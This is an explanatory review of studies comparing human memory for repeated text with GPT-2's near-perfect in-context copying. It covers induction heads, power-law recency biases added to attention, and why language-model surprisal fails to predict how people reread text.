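The 100 participants, recruited online, saw the text one word at a time, with each word shown for 400 milliseconds. About every 13 words, the text stopped and they had ten seconds to type the next word, with the last ten words in view. In the paper's example, the screen shows "everything waiting for the light to change we're at this", and the answer is "farmhouse". After a wrong guess, participants saw the correct word before the text continued. They knew from the start that the text would repeat, but they didn't know where.

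The human score for each word was the share of people who typed exactly that word, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small further on other stories so that it would treat every word as a single token. They then gave it each repeated passage in full, with no marker between presentations.

The paper calls the model's score top-1 accuracy, which can only be 0 or 1 for a single word. But the researchers later fitted this score to the human data with a method that only works if the score varies smoothly, so they presumably used the probability of the correct word for that step.

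### The accuracy gap and the fall in correlation

On the first presentation, GPT-2 and the participants had similar accuracy. People predicted common function words easily from the beginning, and their accuracy on other words rose fairly steadily with each presentation. GPT-2's accuracy jumped to a much higher level on the second presentation and stayed there.

The researchers also measured whether the same words were hard to predict for both people and GPT-2. For the 65-word passage about Florida, the correlation between human and GPT-2 accuracy was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

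Vaidya and colleagues take this as evidence that people and GPT-2 use very different kinds of memory. But accuracies close to 100%, like surprisals close to zero, leave little variation to correlate with anything. The table shows this with invented accuracies for four words.

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 30% | 15% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Word 2 | 50% | 25% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
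| Word 3 | 70% | 35% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Word 4 | 90% | 45% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Correlation with people | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model A correlates perfectly with people but is half as accurate. Models B and C never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, yet one has a correlation of 0 and the other 1.

The fall in correlation from 0.87 to 0.05 is expected once GPT-2 is nearly always right, whatever the participants remember. The gap in accuracy is better evidence of a difference in memory, because a ceiling on the model's score can only make the gap smaller.

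In an appendix, the researchers tested GPT-2 alone on a larger sample of 100 random spans of 10 to 570 words. They repeated each span 15 times or until the text filled the model's 1,024-token window, so only spans of 10 or 50 words could reach 15 copies. Perplexity levelled off near its minimum after a few presentations. GPT-2's high accuracy therefore wasn't limited to the five passages, but without human data, the appendix can't show whether the gap between people and the model is equally general.

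### How fair is the comparison?

GPT-2 still had the first presentation of the passage in its context window when it predicted the second, whereas people had to remember it. Someone who could look at the first copy could also score close to 100%. The experiment therefore compares human memory with a model's ability to look up earlier text. That difference is real, but it doesn't mean that people are bad at copying.

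The design probably helped the participants. They knew the text would repeat, they could earn a bonus for good performance, and they learned the right answer after each mistake. Half of each person's prompts also came at the same positions in every presentation, so someone who missed "farmhouse" the first time might later remember the correction rather than the sentence. The other prompts appeared in only one presentation. Comparing the two sets could show how much this practice mattered, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

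Other features worked against the participants, who couldn't slow down or reread and had to stop repeatedly to type. Scoring also required the exact word, so a person who remembered that the Florida storyteller was "jealous" of her new friend would get no credit for typing "envious". Low accuracy can therefore mean either that people forgot the passage or that they remembered its meaning but not its exact wording.

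Five passages are also too few to show what makes repeated text easy or hard for people. Their length, subject and number of presentations all varied at once, and nothing came between the copies. Oh and Linzen call for new studies that vary the amount of text between mentions, the number of items to remember and their positions.

### What people remember after one exposure

An independent experiment supports the finding that people improve only modestly. In *Moment-by-moment tracking of naturalistic learning and its underlying hippocampo-cortical interactions*, Michelmann, Price and colleagues (2021) had 100 people guess nearly every word of the short story "Pie Man", about 963 words in all. Participants normally saw the ten words before each guess and learned the correct word after it. Half had already listened to the story once.

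On average, those who had heard the story guessed 390 words correctly, or 41%, and the others guessed 215, or 22%. One hearing closed about 23% of the gap between the second group's score and a perfect one. Both groups got the same practice and the same corrections, so practice and corrections can't explain the difference, though they might in Vaidya and colleagues' experiment. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 180 words among those who had heard the story.

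The same test couldn't be run on GPT-2 Small because two copies of "Pie Man" don't fit in its context window. The story is also nine times as long as the longest passage Vaidya and colleagues used, which makes it harder to remember. Even so, the people who had heard it guessed wrong more often than right.

People also anticipate a familiar story when nobody asks them to guess words. Michelmann and colleagues asked 205 listeners to press a key whenever one part of the story ended and another began. The second time they heard the story, they pressed about 182 milliseconds earlier. The researchers also recorded brain activity from patients with implanted electrodes, who only listened to the story twice. Activity in auditory areas during the second hearing contained more information about what was coming next than activity during the first.

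Psychologists disagree about how much exact wording people remember. *Emotional Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials* (2021) supports the view that people keep some of a sentence's wording in long-term memory, along with its gist. It contrasts this with an older view that people lose the wording once they have understood the sentence and remember only the gist.

Recognition tests can detect memories too weak for a person to produce the word. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, had people read a 3,772-word book chapter without telling them they would be tested, then asked them to judge whether a page was the original or had one word replaced by a synonym. The tested words were unimportant to the chapter's theme, so remembering the gist would help little. Immediately after reading, participants reported some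 feeling of memory for only about a quarter of the tested positions. Kuhbandner concludes that people store lasting memories of exact words without being aware of it.

Someone taking a typing test might recognize that "envious" is the wrong word but be unable to type "jealous" from memory. The test therefore measures how much wording people can produce, and probably underestimates how much they have stored.

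### Where GPT-2's copying shows up

Vaidya and colleagues examined GPT-2's attention to see how the model retrieved the passages. On the 65-word passage, two heads in layer 6 showed the induction stripe, 64 positions back. During the third presentation, these heads attended both 64 and 129 positions back, to the matching words in the two earlier copies. Two other heads in the same layer attended mostly to recent words.

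The researchers then averaged attention over all 12 heads in each layer and measured how much went to the first token, the current token, the five most recent tokens, earlier occurrences of the current word, the words that followed those occurrences, and everything else. Attention to the words that followed earlier occurrences rose sharply at layer 6 and continued through layer 12.

Head 5.1, which had the strongest stripe in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, is in the same layer, because that paper numbers its layers from zero. Attention patterns are only correlational evidence, so Vaidya and colleagues also changed the model.

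### Adding a preference for recent words

Vaidya and colleagues wanted GPT-2's memory to fade with distance. Studies of human memory often find that it declines as a power law, with the number of items recalled after a time t proportional to t⁻ᵈ for some constant d. The researchers added a bias B_h of this form to the attention scores of each head h:

attention output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B_h) V

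B_h(k) = α_h × k^(−exp(β_h))

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of dimensions in each key. The distance k is how many positions back a token is. For each head, α_h sets the strength of the bias and β_h sets how quickly it fades. The printed formula divides by zero for the current token, where k is 0, so the researchers' program must treat that case differently.

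The softmax turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the matching word 64 positions back and 10% to the previous word. If α is 3 and the exponent is −1, the bias multiplies the previous word's share by e³, or about 20, and the matching word's share by only 1.05. After rescaling, the matching word's share drops to about 32%.

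With these values, the bias mainly boosts the nearest few words. The multipliers for a copy 64 words back and one 129 words back differ by only about 2%. The intervention can therefore make all distant text less accessible, but older text fades only slightly more than newer text, whereas in human memory it fades much more. A power law with slower decay would create a larger difference between the two copies.

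The researchers chose α and β for the 12 heads of one layer, 24 numbers in all, to minimize the difference between the model's accuracy and people's:

error = (1/W) Σ Nᵢ [P_human(i) − P_model(i)]²

W is the number of words that people had to guess, Nᵢ is the number of people who guessed word i, and the two P terms are the human and model accuracies on that word. The researchers fitted the bias to one passage at a time and tested it on the other four.

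The researchers also held out 30% of the prompts within the passage used for fitting. When they changed layer 6, the error fell by 52.9% on the fitted prompts and 40.4% on the held-out ones. The held-out prompts are not a very strict test, because they were chosen separately for each presentation, so the same word could be held out in the second presentation but used for fitting in the third.

The results on other passages are better evidence that the bias generalizes. With the bias in layer 6, the correlation with people rose by about 0.2 on later presentations and fell by about 0.03 on the first. Heads in layer 6 attended more to the current word and less to the word that copying required. Copying-like attention also weakened in later layers.

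That change also raised perplexity by more than 40% on other stories that didn't repeat, or about half a bit of extra surprisal per word. Changing layer 9 instead gave the largest gain in correlation on later presentations and raised perplexity by only about 15%, or 0.2 bits per word. Vaidya and colleagues consider layer 9 the best one to change.

### Does the copying have one location?

Vaidya and colleagues expected the bias to help only in layers 6 to 12, where they saw copying-like attention. But the bias brought GPT-2's predictions closer to people's in every layer, with the largest gains in layers 4 to 9. This weakens the paper's claim that the difference from people comes from specific heads in a middle layer.

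The researchers suggest that other mechanisms may contribute to memory, or that changing an early layer may alter the input to later induction heads. The second explanation is plausible, because a bias toward the current word could make previous-token heads attend less to the previous word and weaken the information about it that induction heads use.

Bajaj and colleagues also found that copying was spread across layers in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers reduced the preference for the next word in a list less than removing the same number of heads from across all layers. A single layer may still matter more than others in a model as small as GPT-2 Small.

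### Did the bias make GPT-2's memory more human?

Almost any damage to GPT-2's memory would bring its accuracy on later presentations closer to people's, because the undamaged model is much more accurate than they are. The damage could also raise the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's across words. Once the model is no longer near 100% on every word, its accuracy will again depend on how easy each word is to guess from grammar and topic, which affects people's accuracy too.

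The paper doesn't report two comparisons that would show whether the power law matters. One is with a model with attention disrupted equally at all distances. The other is with GPT-2 when it has no access to the earlier presentations. If GPT-2's accuracies without that access matched people's later guesses just as well, we could infer little about human memory from the biased model's success.

The rise in perplexity is also hard to interpret. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-2's general ability depends on its superhuman recall. But they added the bias to a model that had learned without one, so the mismatch could explain part of the rise. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) instead trained small transformers with fading memory from the start. When memory began to fade immediately, the models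 predicted text slightly worse and made many spelling errors. When the ten most recent tokens stayed fully available, perplexity was 1% to 2% lower than in models with perfect memory.

In *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024) also got lower perplexity by training a model with a recency bias that varied between heads. However, the two studies disagree about whether such biases help predict reading times.

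Both studies suggest that a preference for recent words doesn't necessarily harm prediction if a model is trained with it. But neither study tested repeated passages, and their models may never have learned to copy well, in which case the preference could not have harmed their copying much. Thamma and Heilbron trained their models on only 10 or 100 million words, and Clark and colleagues used models with only two layers, trained on about 2 billion tokens.

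Even a model with the same average accuracy as people may make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues found this when they told models to imitate someone with limited memory in a digit-recall test. Of the models' wrong answers, 87% still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically changed one or two digits in the middle of the list, which people rarely did.

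The researchers then limited the models more directly by having them answer from at most four of their own short notes on the material. This brought scores closer to people's on many tasks, but the models often left off the end of the list. After one wrong digit, their next was also wrong 94% of the time, compared with 71% for people and 56% for models that had only been told to imitate people.

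## Does surprisal on a second reading predict how people reread?

Surprisal predicts how long people look at each word when they reread a text, but only if the model's context leaves out the first reading. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues included the first reading in the context, surprisal fell close to zero and lost almost all its power to predict reading times. People reread faster, but they still slow down at words that are hard to predict from the rest of the paragraph.

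### What surprisal theory predicts

Surprisal theory holds that the less expected a word is, the longer people take to read it. John Hale proposed the idea in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it in 2008. In its usual form, the relation is a straight line:

reading time = a + b × surprisal

For example, if b were 3 milliseconds per bit, a word with a surprisal of 14 bits would take 42 milliseconds longer to read than a word the reader fully expected.

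The probabilities in this theory are the reader's own, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers use a language model's probabilities instead, so the predictions depend on how closely the model matches the reader, as *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) points out. According to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), researchers now often treat the theory and the model's numbers as the same thing.

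Someone rereading a paragraph can base expectations on the first reading as well as on the words so far. The theory therefore implies that a model with an earlier copy of the paragraph in its context should match the reader's expectations more closely, and predict reading times better, than a model without one.

### How 360 people reread news articles

The eye movements come from LaCC Lab's *OneStop*, a public dataset with 152 hours of recordings from 360 native English speakers. Each person read ten *Guardian* articles one paragraph at a time and answered a question after each paragraph. They then reread the tenth article, followed by one of the first nine, with new questions. Half of them also saw each question before reading its paragraph.

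In *Déjà Vu*, Meiri and Berzak (2024) compared first and second readings. On the second, people spent much less time on each word and skipped more words. Their comprehension didn't decline, and among those who saw the questions only afterwards, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.1%.

People also responded less to surprisal when rereading, even after the researchers adjusted for the faster overall pace. The researchers calculated surprisal with GPT-2 from the current paragraph alone. Practice may explain some of this change, because people had already sped up over the first ten articles, but it can't explain all of it. For people who saw the questions only afterwards, the surprisal effect grew stronger again in the twelfth article, which they had first read at least two articles earlier, than in the eleventh, which they had only just read. This suggests some forgetting, but the number of articles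 in between made no detectable difference.

### Surprisal with and without the first reading

Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated surprisal on the second reading using two main types of context. One contained only the earlier words of the current paragraph. The other contained the whole paragraph, followed by those earlier words again. A further version added instructions such as "You will now read the same paragraph again."

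Their measure of reading time was first-pass gaze duration, the time between a reader's eyes first landing on a word and first leaving it. They predicted this time with two regressions. The baseline regression used the frequency and length of the current and previous words, and the other also used the surprisal of both words. For each reading time RTᵢ, the measure of fit is:

ΔLLᵢ = log L(RTᵢ | frequency, length, surprisal) − log L(RTᵢ | frequency, length)

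L is the height of a bell curve, centered on the predicted time, at the actual reading time. Suppose someone looks at a word for 300 milliseconds, and the bell curves have a standard deviation of 100. If the baseline predicts 250 and the regression with surprisal predicts 280, ΔLLᵢ is (50² − 20²) / (2 × 100²), or about 0.1. The researchers averaged ΔLLᵢ over data they had not used to fit the regressions. A positive average means surprisal helps predict reading times.

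The researchers compared 30 language models and used the 70-million-parameter Pythia for the main analysis because it fitted the reading times best. When the model's context left out the first reading, surprisal predicted rereading times, though less well than it predicted first-reading times. A flexible curve fitted no better than a straight line, as the theory predicts.

Adding the first reading made the fit worse. The table gives the p-value for each drop in fit.

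| When readers saw the question | Added to the context | Straight line | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the paragraph | First reading | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Only after the paragraph | First reading and instructions | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Before the paragraph too | First reading and questions | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Before the paragraph too | First reading, questions and instructions | 0.091 | 0.027 |

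The paper describes the drop as significant in all these comparisons, although the p-value of 0.091 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In nearly every case, the remaining fit was not significantly above zero. Second readings provided far fewer reading times than first readings (82,357 compared with 541,875 among people who saw the question only afterwards), which makes small effects harder to detect. But surprisal computed without the first reading as context did predict these same times, so a shortage of data can't explain why surprisal computed with it failed to.

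The other models gave the same result, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned Mistral with 7 billion. Larger models' surprisals on the second presentation were no more useful, although these models might have made better use of the instructions.

Low surprisal alone doesn't explain the poor fit. If every word's surprisal fell to 1% of its original value, a slope 100 times as large would predict reading times equally well. The remaining differences in surprisal must therefore have had little to do with how long people looked at each word. These differences may mostly reflect how easily the model locates the matching position in the earlier copy, which depends on whether the same few words occur elsewhere.

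### The model's context and the reader's session

In the main analysis, the two copies of a paragraph were back to back or had only a question or instructions between them. The readers had a much longer gap. Even when they read the same article twice in a row, they read three to six other paragraphs, with a question after each, before seeing the same paragraph again.

To narrow this difference, Gruteke Klein and colleagues ran a second analysis of the consecutive readings with the small Pythia model. They gave it the article's paragraphs in order, twice, and moved its context window so that it still held the first copy of each paragraph when the model reached the second. The results were similar, so the collapse doesn't depend on putting the copies next to each other.

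They couldn't do the same for the twelfth article, because the full session didn't fit in the context windows their computing power allowed. The original *Guardian* articles average about 650 words, so twelve come to roughly 7,800 words before any questions. That would fit easily in many current models, whose windows can hold tens of thousands or even millions of words, according to Oh and Linzen. A model with the whole session in context would match the reader's experience better, but it would probably still copy, because a larger window gives it more text to look up and doesn't make it forget any of it.

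### Do models remember too well, or does surprisal leave something out?

One of the two explanations Gruteke Klein and colleagues offer for their results is that current models retain the text too well because of their architecture or training. If so, a different design might solve the problem.

The second explanation is that some things affect reading time without changing surprisal. For example, people might skim a sentence because it doesn't matter for their purpose, even if they couldn't have predicted its words. This would conflict with Levy's description of surprisal as a "causal bottleneck", meaning that whatever a reader knows or remembers affects processing time only by changing how expected each word is.

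The collapse on repeated text is better evidence for the first explanation. In the guessing study from the previous section, people often failed to produce words that GPT-2 predicted almost perfectly. Probabilities close to 1 are a bad estimate of what such readers expect, so when these probabilities fail to predict reading times, that isn't a fair test of surprisal theory.

Separate evidence supports the second explanation. People who know the question in advance read differently from people who don't, but when Gruteke Klein and colleagues added the question to the model's context for first readings, the fit did not improve significantly (p = 0.25 for the straight line). Surprisal hadn't collapsed in this case, so excessive copying can't be the reason. Meiri and Berzak also found that, on the second reading, people who knew the question sped up more in the parts of the paragraph that weren't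 needed to answer it. That looks more like a decision about where to spend time than an effect of how predictable the words were.

First-pass gaze duration probably understates the influence of such decisions, because the analysis excludes skipped words. People skip more words when they reread, so the comparison misses part of the benefit of having read the text before.

Both explanations may be partly right. Researchers could separate them by having people guess the words of the repeated *Guardian* paragraphs and calculating surprisal from their guesses. If this surprisal predicted rereading times well, the main problem would be the models' memory. A poor prediction would be stronger evidence against surprisal theory itself.

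Testing a case between perfect memory and none would also help. Suppose a rereader remembers 30% of the words exactly and has forgotten the rest. Averaged over many readers, a word with a surprisal of 14 bits on the first reading would have 9.8 bits on the second, and a word with 2 bits would have 1.4. The effect of surprisal would be weaker but still clearly present, as it is in the eye-movement data.

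Mixing the probabilities makes the difference between the same two words much smaller. If a reader always gave 30% weight to a perfect copy and 70% to ordinary prediction, the words would have surprisals of about 1.7 and 1.1 bits, so the difference would shrink from 12 bits to less than 1. A model with realistic memory therefore has to match how people forget as well as how much they forget.

### The case for less superhuman models

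In 2025, Oh and Linzen argued that researchers who want to model human prediction should make language models less superhuman. Until around 2022, models that predicted text better also tended to predict reading times better. More recent studies found that the strongest models predicted reading times worst.

Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. Models have too much long-term memory of their training data, which lets them predict facts and phrases that most readers don't know. They also have near-perfect short-term memory of the text they are processing, and the rereading results are part of the evidence for this.

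One of their proposals is to train models on far less text. An English-speaking child has typically encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Less training should also weaken copying, which is plausible because the Pythia models began to retrieve repeated noun lists only after 1 to 2 billion tokens.

They also suggest making memory fade by phrase instead of by word, limiting retrieval so that similar items interfere, and returning to recurrent networks. Recurrent models do copy less reliably, but their failures needn't resemble human forgetting. Mamba-2, for instance, failed on long texts partly because it retained old contents too strongly.

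It is less clear how much copying contributes to the poor fit on ordinary, unrepeated text. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that in three of four sets of reading data, the fit to reading times usually peaked around the point in training when induction heads formed, then declined.

Their attempts to show that induction heads caused the decline were less successful. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing heads with higher induction scores tended to improve the fit to one set of data, with a correlation of 0.7. But the pattern was reversed in their small GPT-2 models, and none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on the attention patterns used for copying. The penalty nearly eliminated those patterns, but improved the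 fit to some sets of reading data and worsened it for others.

Studies of first readings also differ on how much context helps. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that reading times are best predicted by models that behave like n-gram models, which predict each word from a few preceding ones. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), however, shortening the context from the previous 20 words to the previous three weakened the relation between surprisal and the reading times of Chilean Spanish speakers, reducing the standardized effect from 0.073 to 0.050. So more context can help on a first reading, even though adding an exact copy of the text eliminates the fit on a second.

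### Why the fading-memory experiment leaves rereading open

Thamma and Heilbron tested one kind of limited memory directly by training small transformers whose attention to earlier tokens faded with distance. They multiplied the attention given to a token d positions back by:

B(d) = 1, if d < E

B(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1) / (n − E)]^(1/(eα)), if E ≤ d < n

The most recent E tokens stay fully available. For older tokens, the multiplier falls, reaching zero at the far edge of the n-token window. A larger α makes it fall faster at first. The constant e is about 2.718.

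For the main comparison, they set E to 10 and α to 2. They trained models in pairs that differed only in their memory, with the same initial random parameters and the same data in the same order. Fading memory slightly improved next-word prediction. It also improved accuracy on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, by 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after 100 million.

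However, the models with fading memory predicted reading times worse. On stories that 181 people read word by word at their own pace, the total improvement in log-likelihood from adding surprisal was 176 lower with the smaller training set and 98 lower with the larger one. On eye movements from ten newspaper readers, it was 17 and 18 lower, respectively. These are totals over each dataset, so they aren't directly comparable to the per-word averages in the rereading study.

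The explanations that Thamma and Heilbron considered don't fully account for this. Their models had far too little training data to become superhuman in the usual way. The fit was worst for rare words, but not because the models found those words too easy to predict, as they would have if they had memorized them.

These results show that a more human-like memory doesn't guarantee more human-like predictions. But all the reading times came from first readings, when the model had no earlier copy of the text to look up. On a second reading, an ordinary model's surprisals are nearly useless for predicting reading times, so weakening its memory could help much more. The recency bias in the guessing study fit this pattern, helping on later presentations but not on the first.

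Fading memory might not prevent copying. Thamma and Heilbron note that, because of a later rescaling step, only the relative pattern of attention matters for learning. If so, a head that gives nearly all its attention to the word it needs to copy could still pass that word on after the multiplier has reduced its weight. Testing these models on repeated sentences would show whether they had lost the ability to copy.

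To be useful here, a fading-memory model would also have to predict rereading times better than surprisal calculated without the first reading in the context. Leaving out the first reading is equivalent to forgetting it completely, and surprisal calculated this way already predicts rereading to some extent.

### Brain responses to repeated words

Brain recordings also show that people process repeated words more easily. The usual measure is the N400, a negative voltage on the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the word is predictable. Surprisal from language models generally predicts the N400's size well, although *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) also found clear limitations in the two recurrent models it tested.

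In *Predictability's aftermath*, Rommers and Federmeier (2018) showed 30 people sentences one word at a time. The last word of some sentences, such as "car", appeared again at the end of a different sentence, with two other sentences in between. The N400 was smaller for these repeated words than for words that had not appeared before. Each word stayed on the screen for a fixed time, so skipping or faster reading can't explain the smaller response, though people might still have paid less attention to the repeated words.

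This experiment repeated single words in new surroundings, which makes it more like a test of contextual entrainment than of copying a whole sentence. Rommers and Federmeier cite earlier research in which the reduction lasted 45 minutes when the whole sentence was repeated exactly. In lists of words, it disappeared within 15 to 20 minutes.

The reduction also tended to be smaller when the word had been predictable the first time. The final sentence was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the first encounter. Rommers and Federmeier conclude that people process predictable words less thoroughly and retain less of them. But a transformer stores a key and a value for every token in its window, however predictable the token was. Running the same sentences through a language model would show whether its surprisal on the repeated word also depends on how predictable that word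 was the first time.
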